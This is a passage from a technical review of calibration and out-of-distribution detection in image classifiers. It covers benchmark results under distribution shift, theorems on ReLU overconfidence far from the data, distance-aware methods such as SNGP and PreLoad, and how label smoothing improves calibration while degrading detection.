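The comparison covered plain networks and several methods for improving their uncertainty estimates. Temperature scaling used clean validation data. The dropout method kept switching off random parts of the network at test time and averaged many predictions. The ensembles averaged the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. Stochastic variational inference learned a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The comparison also included versions of dropout and variational inference that affected only the last layer, to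 reduce computation.

Four of these methods had the following ECEs across the corrupted test sets. A quarter of the test sets had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
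| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the median ECE by more than 60%, and dropout had a slightly lower median than the ensemble. At the upper quartile, however, the ensemble had a much lower ECE than dropout, and with temperature scaling a quarter of the corrupted sets still had an ECE of at least 0.18. Network size did not explain the ensemble's advantage, since doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help at medium or heavy shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

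For every method, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse as the data shifted, and good calibration on clean data usually did not carry over to shifted data. On the advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Results on the digits were a poor guide to other tasks. Variational inference did best on shifted digits, despite the lowest accuracy on clean ones, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on larger datasets.

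They plotted the accuracy of all predictions above each confidence threshold for mixtures of known and unknown inputs. One such test used DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones. Even the best method's predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right less than 65% of the time. That figure applies only to this test's mix of known and unknown sequences.

Tomani and Buettner used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. They measured calibration on the 113 of its 313 classes that are also in ImageNet, and entropy and confidence on the other 200. Since both groups come from the same collection, a difference in confidence between them is less likely to come from photographic style. In another test, they stretched handwritten digits vertically. Entropy rose with the amount of stretching for every method, but for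 most it rose too slowly to match the fall in accuracy, so rising uncertainty alone is weak evidence of good calibration.

### The full-spectrum test

OpenOOD v1.5 covers the far end of the series in more detail. For CIFAR-10, its near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs of objects. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same original collection, so their pictures differ mainly in class rather than general appearance. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures because their subjects overlapped with CIFAR. The far-OOD sets are the digits, house numbers, textures and scenes mentioned earlier.

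For ImageNet, the division into near-OOD and far-OOD sets is based on the results of existing detectors. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images selected by hand. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

In the standard test, a detector must separate these OOD pictures from clean ImageNet photographs. The full-spectrum test adds shifted pictures of known classes, which the detector must also accept. The added pictures are 10,000 from ImageNet-C, spread over 15 corruption types and five severities, and all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. Both tests use the same OOD pictures, so any drop in AUROC comes from the added pictures of known classes.

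For most methods, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points. With plain confidence as the score, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD pictures and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD ones. The AUROC for a mixed set of known pictures is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. Shifted pictures make up about half of this set, so the overall 60.8% implies that their own AUROC against near-OOD pictures was a little below 50%. Confidence was therefore no better than guessing at telling a shifted picture of a known class from a picture of a similar unknown class.

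MOS, which sorts classes into broad groups before choosing within a group, had the smallest drop. Its near-OOD AUROC fell from 72.9% to 66.2%, which moved it from below plain confidence to above it. The best result, 69.7%, came from combining AugMix, which trains on blends of clean and distorted pictures, with SHE, which compares an input's internal representation with a stored pattern for each class. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses this test and reports that ASH, which removes many of a network's late activations and simplifies the rest, did best among the score-enhancing methods compared.

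Researchers disagree about whether a detector should always accept shifted pictures of known classes. Zhang and colleagues, who count a blurry dog as in-distribution, argue that it should, because rejecting such pictures wastes the classifier's ability to recognise them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to some shifts, such as changes in an object's position in the frame. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), however, points out that some shifts produce inputs on which nobody should trust the model. It describes a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary. Enough blur could hide every marking in a picture that distinguishes a goldfinch from a siskin, even though its label would still be correct.

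The full-spectrum test can also conflict with calibration. The plain ImageNet classifier is right on only 54.4% of the test's known pictures, compared with 76.2% of the clean ones, so it misclassifies almost half of the pictures that the detector must accept. A calibrated classifier should have low confidence in many of these wrong predictions, but the full-spectrum AUROC penalises that low confidence. A system that must name the correct class therefore needs a separate measure of how well its confidence distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones.

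### Bins, sample sizes and averages

The ECE is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated network, because accuracy in each bin varies by chance and the absolute differences between accuracy and confidence can't cancel. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated this with simulated classifiers whose true calibration they knew. They estimate that detecting a calibration error of 2% takes more than 10,000 test inputs, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% can be detected reliably.

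The size of this bias changes along a shift series. If a bin holds n predictions with confidence p, and p is also their true accuracy, the average gap due to chance is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 photographs in 15 equal bins, n is about 67. The average gap is then about 0.02 at p = 0.95 and 0.05 at p = 0.50. If every bin followed this pattern, the ECE would more than double as accuracy fell, even though calibration remained perfect.

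Wide bins can make the ECE too low, as in the earlier example with a single bin. Minderer and colleagues found that these biases can reverse a conclusion. In one family of ResNets, more accurate models had a lower ECE with some numbers of bins and a higher ECE with others.

Bins with equal numbers of predictions reduce the bias. Roelofs and colleagues also propose using the largest number of these bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They tested ten networks, each with three recalibration methods. Selecting the method by standard ECE gave the best one for three networks, and selecting by their measure gave it for seven. However, their argument that accuracy should rise with confidence excludes shifts between datasets, so it needs checking on shifted inputs.

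A simulation can show what ECE a perfectly calibrated network would typically get on any test set. It keeps the network's confidences but randomly marks each prediction right or wrong, with the probability of being right equal to the confidence. Repeating this many times gives a range of ECEs, and only an ECE clearly above that range is evidence of miscalibration.

In *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) write that no estimator of calibration error is widely accepted as satisfactory. They compare corrections to the same network by how much each changes the network's Brier score. A correction that works only on the network's outputs cannot make them more informative about the classes, so any expected improvement in the score must come from better calibration.

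This reasoning doesn't apply between steps of the series, where the task gets harder. If the finch network were perfectly calibrated at each step, gave all its predictions there the same confidence and split the remaining probability evenly, its Brier score would still rise from 0.11 at 94% accuracy to 0.61 at 52%. Definitions of the score also vary. The formula in Ovadia and colleagues divides by the number of classes, which would limit scores on ImageNet to 0.002. They report a median of 0.733 for the plain network, so their results must leave out the division.

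Combining several severities before computing the ECE can hide opposite errors, which cancel out as they did for the front-lit and backlit photographs in the earlier example. Tomani and Buettner combine ten strengths of each distortion in this way. On that measure, evidential deep learning came second on handwritten digits, with an average ECE of 0.102 compared with 0.243 for the standard network. But it was clearly underconfident on clean digits, which shows why results should be reported separately for each step.

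### The choice of shifts and the meaning of distance

Synthetic corruptions are easy to generate and vary in strength, but they may not predict what happens under natural shifts, so Roschewitz and colleagues used only realistic shifts in their eight-task study. Minderer and colleagues, however, found that across model families, the models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on the natural shifts they tested. Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of improving calibration and found that results on clean data were a poor guide to results on shifted data. Clean data may therefore be more useful for choosing a model family than for choosing a calibration method, but both choices still require measuring calibration on natural shifts.

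Natural test sets have their own biases. ImageNet-A consists of pictures chosen because a ResNet misclassified them, so it may be unusually hard for similar networks. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A also each cover only 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes, and Minderer and colleagues keep only the logits for those classes. Removing the other classes from the softmax sum raises the probability of each remaining class, so these confidences are not directly comparable with those from the full classifier.

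The order of the series is also partly a choice. Blur and noise at severity 3 need not be equally difficult. Appearance and class can change independently. A pencil sketch of a goldfinch looks less like the training photographs than a sharp picture of a serin does, but only the serin belongs to an unknown class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) stresses that shifts of the same type can also carry different risks and call for different responses.

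For known classes, plotting the signed gap against accuracy avoids treating severity as a common scale. For unknown classes, results for each dataset are more informative than an average labelled "near" or "far". In 2023, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv proposed another solution, sorting unknown pictures by how difficult they are for the detector under test. Zhang and colleagues object that each detector then gets different pictures at each level, which makes detectors hard to compare.

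### Overlap between training outliers and test classes

Some detectors train on outliers, and if these include the classes used for testing, the task becomes ordinary supervised classification. The first version of OpenOOD had this flaw. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR. The remaining 597 classes supply the training outliers for the CIFAR tests. Zhang and colleagues also set aside 20 classes, separate from the test classes, for adjusting a detector's settings, because some earlier studies had used the test pictures for this.

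Classes with different names can still contain similar images. The 597 outlier classes resemble those in Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets, and Zhang and colleagues attribute outlier exposure's strong performance on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 to this resemblance. Visible artefacts from image processing also make detection trivial in resized versions of two popular OOD datasets, so OpenOOD v1.5 excludes those versions.

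## How ordinarily trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training uses only labelled examples of the known classes, so it does not directly set the network's confidence on other inputs. A theorem implies that confidence approaches 1 far from the training data, yet in most experiments with real pictures and texts, confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. These findings are compatible because they concern inputs that differ from the training data in different ways.

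### Why confidence can rise with distance

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as the on-off pattern stays the same, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

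Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this structure to prove their theorem. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t, which traces a straight ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, it must end up in one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

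z_k(tx) = t (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are the weights and the constant for class k in that region. The gap between the logits of classes k and j is t (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j). Unless the two slopes are equal, this gap grows without limit, and the softmax pushes the probability of the leading class towards 1.

Suppose the logits of two classes rise at 0.5 and 0.3 per unit of distance. The gap between them is then 0.2 times the distance, so confidence is 0.88 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 50. If the logits are divided by 10, as temperature scaling might do, confidence still reaches 0.88, but at distance 100 instead of 10.

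The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes a case of constant output. The paper tests several CIFAR-10 networks along 100 paths that start at CIFAR-100 images and continue in random noise directions. Even networks with low confidence on the original image reached maximal confidence far from it, but one network stayed unconfident on every path. Far from the starting image, all the units in that network's last hidden layer were off, so its logits stopped changing.

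Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, using random images with pixel values multiplied by 10,000. Standard networks trained on five image datasets had an FPR95 between 99.4% and 100%. The CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 3.4%, which means it almost always gave the far-away inputs higher confidence than real test photographs.

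The theorem doesn't cover every modern network. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation does not bound them on unfamiliar inputs. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, so their confidence need not approach 1 along a ray. A bound on the logits can still be far too loose to be useful, since with two classes a gap of 10 between the logits is enough for a confidence of 0.99995. The large vision transformer that Dong and colleagues tested was badly calibrated even on sketches of known classes.

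### Why confidence usually falls on real images

The ray argument needs inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. If they run from 0 to 1, multiplying a goldfinch photograph by 10,000 doesn't produce a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that the usual two-dimensional illustrations of overconfidence are misleading for this reason. When an input consists of two numbers, magnifying it is the most obvious way to produce an outlier, whereas an unfamiliar photograph usually has a different subject in the same range of brightness.

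Pearce and his co-authors wanted to explain why plain softmax confidence reaches AUROCs of 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures, when many papers say that it cannot register unfamiliarity. Methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points. The explanation starts from the last layer, where the logit of class k is

z_k = |w_k| × |h| × cos θ_k

Here h is the vector of features the network extracts from the input, w_k is the weight vector of class k, and θ_k is the angle between them. Training tends to give the weight vectors similar lengths and spread them evenly, which for three classes means 120° apart. An unfamiliar input gets low confidence if its features fall close to a boundary between classes, and even spacing makes this low-confidence region larger.

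Pearce and colleagues tested whether the spacing matters by freezing the weight vectors of a small network in various arrangements and training the rest on three handwritten digits. Every arrangement gave an accuracy of about 99.5%. Only the evenly spaced vectors and those left free to train gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from pictures of clothing.

The features provide the other half of the explanation. The later layers respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes, and an unfamiliar picture rarely contains those details in the usual combinations. Its feature vector therefore tends to be shorter or to point in an unusual direction. Suppose the three finch classes have weight vectors of length 1, spaced 120° apart. A feature vector that points along the goldfinch vector gives a confidence of 0.995 at length 4, 0.91 at length 2 and 0.69 at length 1. Turning the length-4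 vector 50° towards the siskin vector lowers the confidence to 0.77.

Pearce and his co-authors also searched for inputs that pass through this filter. They trained a network on images of digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had recognisable features of digits.

They then measured why detection sometimes fails. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on each of five small-image datasets, using the other four as OOD data. Output entropy gave an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a density model fitted to the last-layer features gave 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference mainly to extrapolation, in which unfamiliar inputs land in regions where the network is confident despite having no training data there. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, up to 100%, to overlap,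 in which unfamiliar and familiar inputs have the same features, so no score based on those features can separate them.

The relative size of the two losses varied between datasets. For the CIFAR-100 network, extrapolation caused a loss of 2.0 points and overlap 17.5, while for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, extrapolation caused a loss of 9.7 points and overlap 1.5. The overlap figures may be too high because they also include any errors of the density model. Overlap caused almost no loss for a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on other tasks, but that network only had to separate very different subjects, such as flowers and satellite images.

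### Drift towards a constant output

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern across eight datasets, including photographs, faces and Amazon reviews. To measure how far a test set was from the training data, they trained a small separate model to tell the two apart. Its score is 0.5 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the main network's outputs came to a constant.

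This constant is close to what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution, the best output for a network that has to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that means giving each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. On unfamiliar pictures, a finch network trained on equal numbers of the three species would therefore drift towards a uniform output. If 80% of its training photographs showed goldfinches, it would drift towards a probability of 0.80 for "goldfinch", and its confidence could stay high.

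Kang and colleagues' explanation matches the one based on shorter features. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds constants called biases. Features from training inputs lie mostly in the few directions to which the matrix responds strongly. Features from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so the product is smaller. The signal keeps shrinking in later layers until the output depends mostly on the biases. Kang and colleagues calculated the last layers' output from the biases alone and found that it was close to the optimal constant. They also prove a version of the shrinking effect for simplified ReLU networks, but the proof assumes inputs of length 1 or less, so it does not cover the infinite rays in Hein's theorem.

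The drift can be useful if the constant output corresponds to a cautious action. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the optimal constant is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it abstains more often. This network's advantage over a standard classifier grew with the shift. The comparison slightly favours the reward-predicting network, because the standard classifier never abstained, although the same rewards imply that it should abstain when its confidence is below 0.80.

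Kang and colleagues measured how close outputs came to the constant, but an output can move towards it much too slowly for good calibration. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. They do not yet know which properties of a shift determine how far outputs move towards the constant.

### When confidence doesn't fall, or doesn't fall enough

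Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, compared confidence with accuracy for several image and text networks. In nearly every case confidence fell on unfamiliar inputs, but the size of the drop predicted accuracy poorly. The table shows their results for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For the two kinds of altered photograph, they chose the strength of alteration at which average confidence matched the average for the house numbers.

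| Inputs | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.959 | 0.850 |
| Photographs faded towards a single pixel value | 0.863 | 0.474 |
| Photographs with added noise | 0.863 | 0.247 |
| House numbers | 0.863 | 0.113 |

None of the ten classes is correct for the house numbers, so the 11.3% accuracy on them reflects only chance matches between numbered labels. The two sets of altered photographs do have correct labels. The network had the same average confidence on both but was right almost twice as often on one as on the other, so no formula based on average confidence alone could give both accuracies. Text networks behaved similarly. When a BERT language model trained to sort newsgroup posts was given new topics, its confidence fell from 0.962 to 0.873, while its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 7.4%.

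The clearest exception was a ResNet trained on handwritten digits. As expected, it was less confident on house numbers and clothing than on digits, but its confidence approached 100% as Qadeer and colleagues turned the digits into pure noise or a constant image. They kept the mean and variance of the noisy images fixed, so magnified pixel values can't explain the result. They also didn't search for images that would fool the network.

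A deliberate search easily finds unfamiliar images that a network classifies with high confidence. Meinke and Hein started from 200 images of uniform noise and searched near each one for the input with the highest confidence. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network separated the original noise from real photographs with an AUROC of 96.8%, but its AUROC fell to 0.0% on the images found by the search.

Limits on pixel values therefore stop confidence from growing along an endless ray, but high-confidence images still exist within those limits. In both settings, confidence depends on the length and direction of the last-layer feature vector. This vector grows longer along a ray, while on most unfamiliar photographs it shrinks or points in an unusual direction. On some noise images it evidently neither shrinks nor points in an unusual direction. Confidence often falls on unfamiliar photographs as a by-product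 of training on real images, but a network that has to be unconfident far from its data needs a different design.

### A network with explicit densities

Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network avoids the rise in confidence along rays. Each of its logits is a sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training inputs. Far from all the centres, every logit is close to zero, so the output is close to uniform. They say that obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks is an important open problem.

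Meinke and Hein solved a version of it by building the mixture rule into the network. An ordinary ReLU classifier supplies the class probabilities for known inputs. Two density models, each a combination of 100 bell curves, estimate how common an input is among ID images and among outliers. The rule then mixes the classifier's output with a uniform one. The proof relies on the outlier curves being at least twice as wide as the widest ID curve. Narrow curves fall off faster than wide ones, so the probability q that an input is ID goes to zero with distance, however confident the ReLU classifier becomes.

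For example, suppose inputs are one-dimensional and centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for ID inputs and 2 for outliers. The two kinds are equally common, and the classifier always outputs 1.00 for one of ten classes. The combined confidence is then 0.70 at the centre, 0.38 at distance 2 and 0.10 at distance 4.

In high dimensions the decline is much more abrupt. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. With the same two standard deviations in every dimension, a typical ID input lies about 55 units from the centre, and q stays close to 1 until about 75 units. It then drops from 0.99 to 0.01 over less than 0.2 units. The real model has many centres and a distance adapted to images, so its numbers differ, but a guarantee of low confidence far away doesn't imply that confidence falls gradually with distance.

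For any ε above zero, the theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class probability exceeds (1 + ε)/K. A second result bounds confidence over a whole neighbourhood of an image. Meinke and Hein used it to certify that, on ten-class tasks, their network's confidence stayed at or below 11% throughout the neighbourhoods of the noise images in the search.

The density models add little when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. The network with density models separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 pictures with an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary network and 95.3% for one trained with outlier exposure but no density models. The improvement over the ordinary network seems to come from the outliers in training. The method also needs a large outlier collection and two additional models, and its test error on CIFAR-100 was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for an ordinary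 network.

### SNGP and distance in the hidden layers

SNGP, the distance-aware network of Liu and colleagues, doesn't need outliers. In an ordinary network, confidence depends on how far an input's features lie from the decision boundaries. A strange picture can be far from every training picture and still lie deep on the goldfinch side. SNGP replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on similarity to the training inputs. For two inputs with hidden features h and h′, the similarity is

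exp(−|h − h′|² / 2)

It is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.0003 at distance 4. As an input moves away from all the training data, its similarities approach zero. The average logits then approach zero too, while their variance rises to its maximum. The network usually combines the two as

probabilities = softmax(logits / √(1 + λ × variance))

with λ commonly set to π/8. Smaller logits and a larger variance both bring the output closer to uniform.

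This only helps if unfamiliar inputs are far away after the hidden layers. Ordinary hidden layers may place them next to training inputs, which is the overlap problem again. SNGP therefore also uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between those inputs, then after n blocks that distance is between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ times the original. In a two-dimensional test with two crescent-shaped classes, the network needed both changes to have low confidence away from the training data.

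The bound on distances is loose unless α is small. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, distances can shrink to 0.35 times their original size or grow to 2.6 times. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.001 to 58 times. A very small α isn't practical, because each block then barely transforms its input and the network loses accuracy. The theorem also requires the hidden features to have as many dimensions as the input, whereas most classifiers use fewer. Liu and colleagues accept that distances are only approximately preserved and tune the limit.

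In its developers' benchmarks on images and language, SNGP consistently outperformed other single-network methods in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs. It adds little computation, since training takes two more steps per batch and prediction still takes one pass through the network, with a small overhead. An ensemble needs several passes, and its averaged prediction is still overconfident far from the data if all its members are.

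For inputs near the training data, SNGP depends on its theory's assumption that distances reflect meaningful differences. But a serin and a siskin can look almost alike except for a few markings, and a network that roughly preserves the distance between their photographs will place them close together and give them similar confidence. Liu and colleagues also recommend fitting the overall scale of the variance on ID validation data, which contain no information about how quickly accuracy falls outside that distribution.

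### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid and colleagues add a "none of these" class whose logit grows faster than the others. The logit of an ordinary extra class may not overtake those of the known classes, because it also becomes linear along a ray and may rise more slowly than one of them. Their method, PreLoad, squares each last-layer feature before multiplying it by a positive weight. If the features grow in proportion to distance, the extra logit grows with the square of distance and must eventually exceed the rest.

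In the earlier two-class example, suppose the extra class has a logit of 0.01 times the squared distance. The leading known class has a probability of 0.87 at distance 10, 0.98 at distance 40, 0.50 at distance 50 and 0.002 at distance 60. Confidence still rises at first, then falls steeply. The theorem guarantees only that the extra class eventually becomes the most probable as distance grows. The distance at which this happens depends on the weights, which the network learns from 300,000 random images labelled as the extra class.

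The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The first three columns show FPR95, so lower is better. "Feature density" is a density model fitted to the features of the standard network.

| Method | Far-away inputs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 71.0% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 60.2% | 80.7% | 77.1% |
| Feature density | 0% | 82.4% | 92.8% | 77.3% |
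| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 21.9% | 79.4% | 73.6% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 71.9% |
| PreLoad, fine-tuned | 0% | 46.1% | 88.9% | 76.8% |

The 20% for the ordinary extra class is an average over five runs with an error of 20 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. Squaring the features removes the risk of such a failure. On house numbers, the two kinds of extra class perform about equally well, so most of the gain there must come from the outlier images rather than the squared logit.

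On CIFAR-10 pictures, which resemble the training data most closely, none of the methods beats the standard network. Training PreLoad from scratch lowers accuracy by 5.4 points. Fine-tuning an existing network recovers nearly all of that loss, but the fine-tuned network wrongly accepts 88.9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. In the other direction, with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 pictures, PreLoad reduces FPR95 from 58.8% to 27.3%, though an ordinary extra class does just as well at 26.5%.

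## Label smoothing and what it does to confidence

Label smoothing moves a little probability from the true class to the others in every training label, so that training no longer rewards a network for becoming ever more confident about pictures it already classifies correctly. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to improve the accuracy of an image classifier. It has since become so common in ImageNet training that some papers use it without mentioning it.

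### The smoothed target

A smoothed label mixes the ordinary label with the uniform distribution:

target for class k = (1 − α) y_k + α/K

Here y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, K is the number of classes, and α is the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. (Some papers give the true class exactly 1 − α and divide α among the others, which makes the targets 0.90 and 0.011.)

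With smoothing, the ideal gap between the true class's logit and any other is finite, whereas with an ordinary label it is infinite. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits, so for targets of 0.91 and 0.01 the ideal gap is ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5. If a smoothed network reaches a gap of 6, its confidence is 0.98, which is above the 0.91 target, so training lowers it. The ideal gap grows with the number of classes, from 3.3 for the three finches to 9.1 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

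Label smoothing is the mixture rule with q, the probability that an input is in-distribution, fixed at 0.9 for every training input. A sharp close-up of a goldfinch and a distant shot of one with its head hidden both get a target of 0.933. The softening is the same for every picture, so it carries no information about how far an input lies from the rest of the training data. If a smoothed network is less confident about the serin or the car, the lower confidence comes from something other than its labels.

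### Why calibration improves

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton showed in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) that smoothing can improve calibration as well as accuracy. For example, suppose the finch network classifies all its training photographs correctly but only 94% of new ones. Ordinary training drives its confidence towards 1 on both, which leaves it overconfident by about 0.06 on the new photographs. Smoothing with α = 0.1 drives its confidence towards 0.933 instead, which happens to be close to its accuracy on new photographs. With α = 0.3, its confidence would approach 0.80, making it underconfident by 0.14. Calibration improves only if the amount of smoothing roughly offsets the network's overconfidence.

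Lee and Cheon (2020) found the same pattern in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a 40-layer wide residual network on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with different amounts of smoothing. Without smoothing, the ECEs were 2.4%, 3.9% and 12.1%. As α rose from zero, the ECE fell to a minimum and then climbed again. Accuracy at the minimum was always higher than without smoothing.

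A fixed reduction in confidence can also help under covariate shift, where networks are usually overconfident, but it can't match a gap that grows with the shift. In the invented finch results from earlier, mean confidence was 0.92 on clean photographs and 0.78 at the highest severity of corruption, with accuracies of 0.94 and 0.52. Multiplying confidence by 0.9 and adding 0.033, as the smoothing formula does, gives 0.86 and 0.74. This reduces overconfidence on the corrupted photographs from 0.26 to about 0.22, but leaves confidence on the clean ones 0.08 too low. A real smoothed network won't follow the formula exactly. Roschewitz and colleagues got the best-calibrated uncorrected probabilities under shift by combining smoothing with entropy regularisation, which discourages concentrated outputs.

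### Why detection gets worse

Lee and Cheon also tested whether their networks could separate known inputs from unfamiliar ones, including handwritten digits, clothing and Tiny ImageNet. Smoothing lowered the AUROC at every value of α they tried, and more so at larger values. For the networks trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10, the AUROC dropped sharply once α passed the value with the lowest ECE. Choosing α for calibration therefore avoids the largest drops in AUROC but still lowers it.

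They explain the result by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure. The smoothed loss on a training picture splits into two parts:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × loss against the true label + α × loss against the uniform distribution

Outlier exposure also trains towards the uniform distribution, but only on outliers. Smoothing applies that term to the known pictures themselves, so Lee and Cheon call it outlier exposure of in-distribution data. They also describe it as learning from a teacher network that gives a uniform output for every known picture. (When they used labels from a real teacher instead, the student detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the teacher did.)

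This comparison explains why confidence falls on known inputs. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so smoothing must affect known and unknown inputs differently.

One likely reason is that the penalty for exceeding the target applies only to training images, and none of those show unknown birds. With ordinary labels, the logit gap for an easy goldfinch can grow much larger than the gap for a typical serin. Smoothing pulls the goldfinch's gap back to the target, but the model never trains on the serin. The model's confidence on the serin may fall too, because both pictures pass through the same weights, but nothing in training makes it fall by as much.

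In an extreme case, label smoothing can improve calibration while detection falls to chance. Suppose a finch network trained on ordinary labels gives every known bird a confidence of 0.99, gets 92% of them right, and gives every unknown bird 0.97. Its ECE on known birds is 0.07, and its AUROC for separating known from unknown birds is 100%. With smoothing, its accuracy stays the same, but it gives every known bird 0.92, half the unknown birds 0.91 and the other half 0.93. The ECE falls to zero and the AUROC to 50%.

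### How smoothing disturbs the ranking

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed account. It studies selective classification, a related problem in which a classifier declines its least certain predictions so that it makes fewer mistakes on the rest. Coverage is the share of predictions the classifier accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Like OOD detection, selective classification depends on the order of the scores, but it separates right predictions from wrong ones rather than known classes from unknown ones.

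Xia and colleagues look at the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit, which determines how a training step tends to move that logit. For an ordinary label, the gradient for class k is p_k − y_k, the predicted probability minus the label. For a smoothed label it is p_k minus the smoothed target. Subtracting one from the other leaves

difference for class k = α (y_k − 1/K)

A positive difference means that smoothing pushes the logit down relative to ordinary training. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the difference for the top logit is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 if the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, y_k is 0 for the top class and the difference is −0.01, a slight upward push. The table gives the values for a top class with a probability of 0.95.

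| Prediction on the training picture | Push with an ordinary label | Push with a smoothed label | Effect of smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | up 0.05 | down 0.04 | 0.09 lower |
| Wrong | down 0.95 | down 0.94 | 0.01 higher |

Hard and smoothed labels both strongly correct the network's mistakes, and by almost the same amount. But smoothing also limits the top logit when the prediction is right, which narrows the difference between right and wrong predictions.

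Many pictures are ambiguous, so Xia and his co-authors also give the average version of the formula. The extra downward push on the top logit is

α × (probability that the prediction is right − 1/K)

With the same settings, smoothing lowers confidence by 0.08 for a prediction with a 90% chance of being right and by 0.04 for one with a 50% chance. If two predictions start with equal confidence, smoothing therefore lowers the confidence of the more reliable one further.

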